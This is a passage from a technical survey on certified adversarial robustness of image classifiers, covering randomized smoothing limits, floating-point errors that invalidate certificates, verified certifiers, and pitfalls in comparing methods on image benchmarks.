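There is some reason to doubt those last two results. The theorem needs a bound on the network's real vote share, but the confidence bound only accounts for chance in the Dirichlet samples, and the linear approximation can be far off. For example, the classifier with a flat spot from the second section has a margin that is constant up to 0.05 and reaches zero at 0.06. With $\sigma=0.1$, the other class wins 27% of the votes at $x=0$, and standard smoothing gives a radius of 0.06, which is exact. A linear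 approximation at $x=0$ has slope zero, so it predicts that noise never changes the scores. If we ignore the uncertainty that LBS adds for the last layer's weights, class $A$ would win every sample, and 100,000 samples would give a radius of 0.38.

Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for their certificates, but a linear approximation is reliable only close to the image, and the typical noise vector added to a CIFAR-10 image is dozens of times longer than the certified radius. Unless someone bounds the approximation's error for the network in question, an LBS radius is better read as a fast estimate of what smoothing would certify. An operator could use it to decide which images to certify with 100,000 real votes.

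### The L-infinity norm in high dimension

A smoothing certificate with L2 radius $R$ also certifies an L-infinity radius of $R/\sqrt d$ for images with $d$ values, and this conversion works surprisingly well at small radii. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.435, which covers L-infinity perturbations of 2/255. That is three percentage points more than the best ReLU network from certified training in the last section, although the smoothing guarantee is only probabilistic and some of the smoothed networks used extra data.

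On CIFAR-10, certifying an L-infinity radius of 8/255 through this conversion requires an L2 radius of 1.74. The best SmoothAdv networks certify about 25% of images at an L2 radius of 1.75, compared with 35.8% for certified training and 40.4% for SortNet at 8/255. On ImageNet, they certify 38.2% at an L2 radius of 1.5, which is equivalent to an L-infinity radius slightly below 1/255. Certifying 8/255 on ImageNet would require an L2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that requires noise with a $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

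No better conversion from L2 can certify an L-infinity radius larger than $R/\sqrt d$. The corners of an L-infinity ball of radius $r$ have L2 length $r\sqrt d$, and the theorem is tight in every direction, so for any perturbation longer than $R$, the majority vote changes for some base classifier with the same vote shares. For a uniform brightening, the worst base classifier looks only at the average brightness. Averaging 150,528 noisy values almost cancels the noise. With $\sigma=0.5$, the average has a standard deviation of only a third of a grey level, so an attacker who brightens every value by one level moves the average by three standard deviations.

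Changing the shape of the noise does not avoid the problem either. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a noise distribution protects every base classifier within an L-infinity radius $\varepsilon$, its standard deviation at almost every pixel must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. When a photograph of the same scene has twice the width and height, the tolerable $\sigma$ doubles, but so does $\sqrt d$, so the L-infinity radius stays the same.

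These limits apply to proofs that use only the vote shares. Real networks do more than measure average brightness, so they may well be more robust than smoothing can certify. Proving that extra robustness would require information about the base classifier, such as bounds on its layers, and smoothing would then no longer work with any network.

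## Checking that the software delivers the guarantee

The theorems behind certificates assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. The usual 32-bit floating-point format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits, and rounds after almost every operation. Rounding errors can therefore make a certificate false even when the theorem behind it is true, and so can programming mistakes.

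The two-pixel linear classifier from the first section has an exact L2 radius of 0.3. The nearest float32 number is about 0.300000012, so a program that stores the radius in this format slightly overstates it. A perturbation of length 0.300000005 is within the stored radius but can change the prediction.

An attacker can search for such errors. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, moved inputs towards the decision boundary, stopping just inside the computed radius, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values. They broke over 50% of certificates for random linear classifiers and up to 15% for an MNIST neural network. These figures count an attack as successful if the computed length of the perturbation is within the radius. When a proven upper limit on the length also had to be within the radius, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

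To guard against rounding error, Jin and colleagues recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. The lower limit on the radius is then safe to report. In the two-pixel example, it would be at most 0.29999998. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not sound, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues still found adversarial examples within some radii after subtracting 0.1.

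This protects the certifier's own arithmetic. The classifier also rounds when it computes its scores, and that needs a separate remedy.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

For a Lipschitz-bounded network, the constant $L$ is the most important number to check. If it is too small, every certified radius is too large. Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix $W$ by measuring how much $W$ stretches a trial vector. $W$ stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below.

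Take the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose spectral norm is 2, and start from the vector (1, 1). $W$ maps it to (2, 1), so the first estimate is $\sqrt5/\sqrt2$, or 1.58. Multiplying the vector by $W^\top W$ gives (4, 1), and the estimate rises to 1.96. A start at (0, 1) would give an estimate of 1 forever, because that vector has no component in the direction that $W$ stretches most.

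These errors multiply with depth. Ten such layers in a row have a constant of 1,024, but the product of the first estimates is 98. For an input with a margin of 10, the correct constant gives a certified radius of 0.007 and the estimated one gives 0.072. The decision boundary is 0.010 away, so the certificate from the estimate is false.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with $W_0=W$ and repeatedly computes $W_{k+1}=W_k^\top W_k$, which squares the spectral norm each time. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so after $n$ steps

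$$\|W\|_2\ \le\ \|W_n\|_F^{\,1/2^n}.$$

In the example, $W_1$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{17}$, and the square root of that is 2.03.

| Step | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5811 | 2.2361 |
| 1 | 1.9554 | 2.0305 |
| 2 | 1.9971 | 2.0010 |
| 3 | 1.9998 | 2.000002 |

Stopping Gram iteration early makes the radius too small, which is safe. The method multiplies whole matrices, so it takes more computation than power iteration. A reasonable compromise is to use power iteration during training, where the Lipschitz constant is only used to guide the optimiser, and Gram iteration on the trained weights.

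The repeated squaring quickly produces very large numbers, so the software has to rescale each matrix and add any rounding error to the bound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses exact fractions for this, which took 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses 64-bit arithmetic with a proven limit on its error, which took 19.5 seconds for the same network and gave almost identical bounds.

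### Three faults in GloRo's code

Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the reference code for GloRo networks, which add an extra class for predictions that fail the certificate. One was in the power iteration that estimates a layer's norm. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added $10^{-9}$ to a vector's length before dividing by it. In a layer with small weights, the vector could be much shorter than $10^{-9}$, so the division no longer restored its length to 1 and the estimated norm was too small.

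To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. GloRo's code then gave a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified test images. Leino and colleagues' original GloRo network had a certified accuracy of 63% at this radius.

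Another fault involved ties. When the code computed the score of the extra class, it should have left out only the predicted class, but it also left out every class with the same score. If all the scores were equal, it certified the prediction at any radius, although the input lay exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. In the third fault, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant zero when the weights were around $10^{-38}$, so the code also certified everything.

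Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof covers the code itself and shows that whenever the program certifies a prediction, no perturbation within the radius can change it. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices and applies to fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

The new certifier gave nearly the same results as GloRo's code on networks trained in the normal way. It certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's code. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, the figures were 46.12% and 46.42%. The faults are therefore mainly dangerous when someone supplies a network or an input designed to exploit them.

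### When the network itself rounds

The Dafny proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, so it does not account for the network's rounding errors. Lipschitz bounds are usually pessimistic, but not always by enough to absorb these errors. Murray tested the same three networks from the Dafny study in float32 and found false certificates for all of them, though only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the standard radii, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates.

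Murray then altered the networks, in the MNIST case by adding one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer's biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the scores, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the rounding errors become large compared with the differences between scores.

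The altered network still had 98.33% clean accuracy, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another ordinary 8-bit image within the radius that the network classified differently. The altered CIFAR-10 network had 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this. Rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no constant can bound the change in proportion to the distance. Murray instead keeps the constant of the exact network and subtracts the rounding errors separately. For every rival class $j$, the certificate requires

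$$\hat m_j(x)-L_j\varepsilon-E_{\text{centre}}-E_{\text{ball}}>0 .$$

Here $\hat m_j(x)$ is the lead over class $j$ as the floating-point network computes it, and $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of that lead in exact arithmetic. $E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the rounding error in the lead at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it at every other input in the ball. The program calculates both bounds layer by layer from the weights and checks that no number becomes too large for the floating-point format.

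This test rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It lowered certified accuracy only slightly on MNIST, from 95.40% to 95.17%, but by more than half on CIFAR-10, from 35.95% to 16.96%. Comparing each image's activations with those from a 64-bit run gave tighter error bounds, which raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%.

### Low-precision training

Murray's test certified nothing for networks that run in float16, which has only 11 binary digits of precision. The worst-case rounding error of a sum grows with the number of terms, and at this precision the bound on this error is useless for layers with 2,048 or more inputs.

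Brau and colleagues raise the question of low-precision training for LipNeXt, a billion-parameter Lipschitz network that gets part of its speed from 16-bit arithmetic. Its certificates rely on orthogonal matrices, and rounding makes a matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Rounding a 2,048 × 2,048 orthogonal matrix to float16 could in the worst case raise its spectral norm from 1 to 1.022. Over 64 such matrices, the product of the spectral norms could reach 4. In that case, a certificate that assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 would give a radius four times larger than the network could support.

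Rounding errors rarely combine this badly, so the real effect is probably much smaller. Measuring it requires computing an upper bound from the final, rounded weights. Training in low precision doesn't invalidate the certificates if someone recomputes the constants afterwards and runs the finished network in float32 with an allowance for rounding.

### False proofs from verifiers

Most verification programs, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA, assume that the network and the verifier both compute without rounding. Complete verifiers are particularly vulnerable to rounding errors because they have no margin to absorb them. According to Murray, Jia and Rinard obtained false proofs in 2021 by searching for images almost exactly $\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary. Zombori and colleagues built networks that contained a hidden trigger but that a complete verifier declared robust.

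The deployed network may also differ from the one the verifier analysed. In float32, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A library that adds numbers in a different order can therefore change a network's output. Szász and colleagues used such differences to plant backdoors that activate only in certain software or hardware environments.

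Some verifiers do account for rounding. PyRAT uses rounded intervals, and ERAN includes rounding errors in its linear bounds. Accounting for rounding can greatly weaken the result. In Murray's tests on a CIFAR-10 network, ERAN's GPU version gave a certified accuracy of 41.26% with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.02% with 32-bit arithmetic. Murray used networks trained for Lipschitz certificates, so the drop might be smaller on other networks.

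VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, relies on disagreements between tools to catch false proofs. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the second must supply the input, which the organisers run through onnxruntime, a standard program for executing networks. In 2025 they ignored the outputs the tools had recorded, because some were missing or differed from onnxruntime's. If the counterexample is valid, the tool that reported a proof receives the 150-point penalty.

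A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. NNV's 19 known errors on CIFAR-100 lose it 2,850 points, more than the 1,710 that its other 171 proofs could earn. These errors may not come from rounding. In a description included by Kaulen and colleagues, NNV's developers say that one of its methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees.

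The penalty for a false proof applies only if some tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns ten points, just as a correct one does. A clean record in the competition is therefore good evidence that a verifier is reliable, but it does not prove that the verifier is sound.

### Noise that reveals its source

Randomized smoothing is vulnerable to rounding in a different way. Its theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. In floating point, a classifier can use the last digits of a noisy copy to identify which image the program added the noise to.

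*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a one-pixel example in which rounding produces a false certificate. The classifier subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the original. In exact arithmetic it always does. In floating point, nearly every noisy copy of 210/255 passes, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. With $\sigma=0.5$ and 100,000 votes, the usual Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, although the prediction changes at 0, only 0.82 away.

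The same trick works on photographs. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that sorts 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two classes with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3, although every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could combine this classifier with a normal network to pass an inspection on a known test set.

The remedy rounds every noisy pixel to a whole grey level. The program draws these whole numbers directly, using random integers and probabilities calculated to high precision, so no telltale digits remain. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius drops to the correct value, 0.6. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Certification took 9.82 seconds per image without the remedy. With it, certification took 9.87 seconds when the program drew the noise once and reused it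 for all images, and 31.70 seconds when it drew new noise for each image.

The base classifier must also classify each noisy copy independently of the others. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another after that. A less contrived example is a network left in training mode, where batch normalisation makes each prediction depend on the other copies in the batch.

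### Statistical errors over many images

If a smoothing program uses the same votes to select a class and to certify it, the stated error rate no longer holds. Suppose two classes each have a true vote share of 50%. Either one could get enough votes by chance to be certified, so the chance of a false certificate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Reusing votes raises the error rate more when the program tries many settings and reports the largest radius. With 20 settings, the error rate could be as high as 2%. The remedy is to make every choice on one sample and compute the confidence bound on a fresh one.

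Even correct software produces errors at the permitted rate. With an error rate of 0.001 per image, a test set of 10,000 images may contain about ten certificates whose confidence bound is wrong. Ten images are 0.1% of the test set, so this barely affects certified accuracy. It matters more if an operator needs every certificate to hold, because at that rate at least one error is almost certain. Some of the affected images may still be robust, since a wrong bound on the votes does not mean that an adversarial example exists.

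To have 99.9% confidence in all 10,000 certificates together, the operator can lower the error rate to 0.0000001 per image. This reduces the certified radii only slightly. The largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify falls from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.60\sigma$, and the radius for an image with 99.1% of the votes at $\sigma=0.5$ falls from 1.16 to 1.15.

Reusing the same noise for every image leaves the expected number of errors unchanged, but the errors are no longer independent. One unlucky draw could invalidate many certificates at once, while most draws would invalidate none. The stricter error rate still works because it does not assume independence.

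### What a machine-checked proof covers

Sun and colleagues formalised all the theorems behind dual randomized smoothing in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The method combines a certificate for the noise level, which fails with probability at most $\beta$, with one for the class, which fails with probability at most $\alpha$. The main theorem states that the combined certificate holds with probability at least $1-\alpha-\beta$, even if the two errors are correlated.

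A Lean proof rules out gaps in this argument, but it does not cover the software that produces the two certificates. The theorem would remain true even if the program reused its selection votes, confused $\sigma$ with $\sigma^2$ or added noise in floating point. Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended claim, so someone still has to read the definitions and any added axioms.

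The Dafny proof covers more, since it applies to the certifier's code, but it leaves out the network's rounding. Murray proved the theory of that rounding in Rocq, another proof checker, but ran the experiments with an unverified Python program. As a test, Murray confirmed that the program's calculations without rounding terms exactly matched the Dafny certifier's outputs on three networks.

### A checklist for auditors

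An auditor can start with attacks, since a single success is enough to disprove a certificate.

1. Attack the certified inputs within their certified radii. Include inputs with tied scores and floating-point values just inside the radius, which ordinary gradient attacks miss. Check the length of any successful perturbation in exact arithmetic. For smoothing, attack the vote and allow for the permitted error rate.

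2. Recompute every Lipschitz constant from above, using the final weights. For a ReLU network, then halve the weights and biases of one hidden layer and double the weights of the next. The scores should stay the same, and so should the certificates, apart from tiny rounding differences.

3. Round outward throughout: margins down, constants up and radii down. Add an allowance for the network's own rounding. For smoothing, use whole-number noise, fresh votes for the confidence bound and an error rate that suits the number of images.

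4. Test the deployed build with the same weights, image preprocessing, number format, libraries and hardware that users will have. Compare its scores with those of a 64-bit run. If they differ by more than the rounding allowance, the certificate does not cover the deployed network. Repeat the test after every software update, since a new library version may add numbers in a different order.

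## Comparing methods on image benchmarks

Researchers rank methods that have sound certificates by certified accuracy. Two certified accuracies are directly comparable only if they are measured on the same dataset, with the same norm and radius. Even then, a difference can come from a larger network, extra training data, a stronger verifier or more careful tuning.

### The usual settings

Researchers working on each approach have settled on their own datasets and radii. CIFAR-100, which appears below, has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but has 100 classes.

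| Route | Norm | Datasets and radii | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training plus verification | L-infinity | MNIST: 0.1, 0.3; CIFAR-10: 2/255, 8/255; TinyImageNet: 1/255 | Nearly always CNN7 |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | L2 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet: 36/255, 72/255, 108/255; ImageNet: 36/255, 1 | A new design in most papers, from 18 million to 2 billion parameters |
| Randomized smoothing | L2 | CIFAR-10: 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0; ImageNet: 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 3.0 | Any classifier |

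CNN7, the network from the earlier section on certified training, has five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, and more than ten million parameters. Distance-based networks such as SortNet use the same radii as the first row but need their own architecture.

### Which numbers belong side by side

On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt network reaches a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an L2 radius of 36/255, and AD-CERT reaches 35.84% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. These results cannot be ranked against each other because neither perturbation ball contains the other.

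Certified accuracies at different radii in the same norm can sometimes be compared, because a network's certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. LipNeXt reaches 55.8% at radius 108/255 (about 0.424), so it can reach at most 55.8% at 0.5. Smoothing with a fine-tuned diffusion denoiser reaches 65.5% at 0.5, which is higher, although its guarantee is only probabilistic. These results don't show which method is better at 0.25, because the denoiser reaches 79.3% there and LipNeXt's accuracy could be anywhere between 68.6% (its result at 0.282) and 81.7% (its result at 0.141).

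A comparison between routes also depends on which method represents each one. Mao and colleagues compared certified training with an adaptive smoothing method from 2024 and concluded that deterministic methods dominate in the L-infinity norm. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the smoothing method reached a certified accuracy of 51.98%, and MTL-IBP, a certified training method, reached 64.41%. But the smoothed networks of Salman and colleagues had already reached 68.2% at this radius in 2019, some of them with extra data. The conclusion is better supported at 8/255, where MTL-IBP reached 35.41%, compared with about 25% for Salman's networks and 14.57% for the adaptive method.

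### Network size and generated images

Papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks often compare networks of very different sizes. On TinyImageNet at radius 36/255, BRONet has a certified accuracy of 29.0% with 75 million parameters, while LipNeXt has 35.0% with 256 million and 32.0% with 64 million. About half of LipNeXt's six-point lead therefore comes from its design and half from its extra size. Hu and colleagues also report an eight-point improvement on ImageNet at radius 1, but they compare a network of two billion parameters with one of 51 million.

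Generated training images can reverse a ranking if only one method uses them. On CIFAR-100 at 36/255, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 44.1% to 40.2% when both train on the original images only, and by 51.2% to 49.1% when both also use generated ones. But BRONet with generated images beats LipNeXt without them by five points.

### The verifier and its time limit

In certified training, the choice of verifier can matter more than the choice of training method. Mao and colleagues verified the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 in three ways, and each column adds a stronger verification method to those used in the column before.

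| Training method | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The methods rank in reverse order in the last column compared with the first. The IBP network is therefore the best choice for an operator who can compute only interval bounds at test time, even though it ranks last when the networks are verified with branch and bound.

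The choice among strong verifiers hardly matters. When Mao and colleagues ran two branch-and-bound verifiers, MN-BaB and OVAL, on the same 10,000 images, the verifiers gave different results on 15 images at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and on nine at 8/255.

A long time limit for verification raises certified accuracy slightly but rarely changes which networks perform best. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit for α,β-CROWN from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and found that the best CIFAR-10 networks stayed essentially the same. The total verification time at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for their best MTL-IBP networks and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to select the same networks. They recommend short limits for choosing between networks and long ones only for the final figures.

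### How many test images

Certified accuracy on a sample of test images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true share and $n$ the number of images. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points with 500 images, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. Hu and colleagues point out that the computation needed for smoothing has limited most of its evaluations to at most 1,000 images. A two-point lead in a smoothing table may therefore be due to chance.

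Testing both methods on the same images removes much of this error, because networks mostly fail on the same images, as they do on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues could certify 2,268 images for all six of their networks and 5,206 for none. The methods' results can differ only on the remaining quarter of the test set. If two papers use different subsets, one may score higher only because its subset has more easy images.

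### Random seeds

For each method, Mao and colleagues trained networks with three random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 0.09 points for TAPS to 0.68 for IBP. STAPS averaged 63.96% and MTL-IBP 64.00%, a difference too small to favor either method. At 8/255, four of the six methods averaged between 34.97% and 35.32%, again a difference no larger than the variation between seeds.

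Many earlier papers ran three seeds and published only the best result. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points across seeds, the best of three runs is on average about 0.34 points above the mean, which is as large as some of the improvements those papers reported.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found much larger variation. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with photographs of the Martian surface, which the networks classified as showing frost or not, and stopped training at 84% accuracy. The table gives some of their results for L-infinity perturbations.

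| Dataset | Radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The clean accuracies of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but the share of inputs certified differed by 83 points between the best and worst networks. Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers on certified robustness that gave no confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, less than the highest standard deviation on either dataset. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

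That conclusion is too strong for certified training. Le and Cao trained their networks with the ordinary loss, and their MNIST radii are less than a tenth of the smallest standard radius, 0.1. At that radius, Mao and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.10 points for networks trained to be certifiable. The table helps explain the difference because the mean share drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 of extra radius, so a network that tolerates perturbations only 15% larger than another can have a far higher score.

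The small test sample also contributes to the variation in the Mars results. With 100 images, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to five points, close to most of the standard deviations reported for that dataset. Le and Cao split the images into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6%, so the differences between networks were real. On the Mars images it was as low as 31.1%, so a network that scored high on one half often did not on the other.

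Le and Cao are right to recommend publishing the variation between seeds, whatever the training method. The variation depends so strongly on the training and the radius that researchers have to measure it for their own networks instead of using a figure from another paper.

### What uniform tuning changed

Authors usually tune their own method, choosing training settings such as the learning rate or the weight on the interval loss, but copy the results of older methods from earlier papers. This puts the older methods at a disadvantage. To correct this, Mao and colleagues implemented six certified training methods and two forms of adversarial training in one library, CTBench. They used CNN7, one fixed seed and one verifier throughout, and limited the verifier to 1,000 seconds per image. For each method, they tuned the training radius, the strength of a penalty on large weights, the share of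 the ordinary loss and the settings specific to that method.

They also fixed errors in the handling of batch normalisation. In some earlier code, a training step used the current batch's statistics for the ordinary loss but running averages for the robust loss, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks.

Almost every method improved, and the older ones often improved most. The next table shows how many points higher MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was than IBP's, first in the original papers and then in CTBench.

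| Setting | Original papers | CTBench |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

MTL-IBP has a real advantage on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but almost none in the other three settings. Mao and colleagues could partly separate the causes of IBP's improvement on MNIST at 0.3. The original paper reported 93.10%, the same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so most of the gain came from tuning.

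### Fronts instead of single points

CTBench reports one network per method and setting, which Mao and colleagues chose mainly for its certified accuracy. But the same method can produce networks with higher clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues argue that a comparison should cover this whole range. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in at least one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front.

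To find the front for each method, they ran an optimiser with three random seeds, trying 100 combinations of settings for each seed. After each trial, the optimiser fitted a statistical model to predict both accuracies for untested settings, then tried the settings most likely to extend the front. Running branch and bound on every network would have taken too long, so they scored the trials with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. They then merged the three fronts, removed near-duplicates and ran α,β-CROWN on the remaining networks.

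This allows a fair comparison of four methods, each with the same network and search budget. Kaulen and colleagues list one or two networks per method from the fronts for comparison with earlier work. The table below includes those with the highest certified accuracy, and each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The time limit per image was 300 seconds on MNIST and 1,000 seconds on the other datasets.

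| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.52% / 94.00% | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.94% / 93.25% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 98.75% / 93.55% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66% / 93.73% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

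Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as ties because that was the largest standard deviation they measured across seeds. By this rule, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP tie in certified accuracy on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All four methods have networks on the combined front at 8/255, which supports the view that certified accuracy there has stalled since the first interval-based methods.

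The older methods improved a lot with tuning. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy over its CTBench result. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to gradually shifting from the ordinary loss to the interval loss early in training, a step that later researchers had dropped. They call the older methods competitive, which is fair at 8/255 but less so at 2/255, where CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy is still 3.6 points below MTL-IBP's and only SABR and MTL-IBP appear on the combined front.

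SABR gained most on TinyImageNet, where its certified accuracy rose from 20.96% in CTBench to 28.86%. Retuning also improved MTL-IBP, which affects how newer methods compare with it. AD-CERT, from 2026, has 40.06% clean and 28.19% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, and Melis and colleagues presented this as an improvement on the 27.73% certified accuracy that CTBench reported for MTL-IBP. The retuned MTL-IBP has almost the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT and 2.5 points higher certified accuracy.

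Even this comparison may not be exact, because the networks called CNN7 may differ slightly. To save computation on TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues doubled the stride (the step by which the filter moves across the image) of CNN7's last convolution. Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on Mao and colleagues' code, whereas Kaulen and colleagues describe a single CNN7 for all datasets.

The search relies on fast verifiers, which can rank networks differently from complete verification with branch and bound. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the orders are identical, was 0.76 on average but only 0.33 for the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. The search may therefore have missed better MTL-IBP networks in that setting.

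The search also takes a lot of computing time. For MTL-IBP, it took 237 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1,577 hours on TinyImageNet, with one H100 processor per run. Fifty trials per seed usually approximated the front well, although some fronts improved markedly after the 75th trial. A team that has good settings for a method can instead vary only its main trade-off weight. When Kaulen and colleagues did this for MTL-IBP with 20 weights, the front was competitive with the full search's at 8/255 and somewhat worse at 2/255.

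### Tuning on the test images

All the certified training results above share a flaw. The researchers chose the settings based on accuracy on the test images, then reported accuracy on the same images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, but they call the practice problematic.

The bias from choosing settings on the test images grows with the number of settings tried. If 20 settings are equally good and random variation gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest score will on average be 0.75 points too high. The proper procedure is to choose the settings on a validation set held out from the training data and use the test images only once, at the end.

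Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 in this way, with 20% of the training images as the validation set. At 2/255, the fronts from test-set tuning dominated those from validation-set tuning for all four methods. At 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these methods work on new images. Part of the gap may instead come from training on fewer images, since a fifth were set aside for validation.

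Tuning on the test set makes certified accuracy a biased estimate of the share of future images that will get a certificate, though it does not make any certificate false. If all methods had the same number of tuning trials, the bias should affect them similarly, so the table above is still useful for ranking them. But a new method with 300 trials would have an unfair advantage over an old one with ten.

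### Average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarise a classifier by its average certified radius (ACR). Each of the $n$ test images contributes its certified radius $r_i$ if the prediction is correct, and zero if the prediction is wrong or the classifier abstains:

$$\text{ACR}=\frac1n\sum_{i\,\text{correct}} r_i .$$

The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with $\sigma=0.5$, it is about 0.5.

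The average certified radius rises far more from larger radii on easy images than from new certificates on hard ones. With $\sigma=0.5$, raising an easy image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from 1.16 to 1.55, a gain of 0.38. Raising a hard image's share from just under half to 60% certifies it for the first time, but with a radius of only 0.13. A researcher can therefore improve the average by giving up the certificates on three such hard images in exchange for that gain on one easy image.

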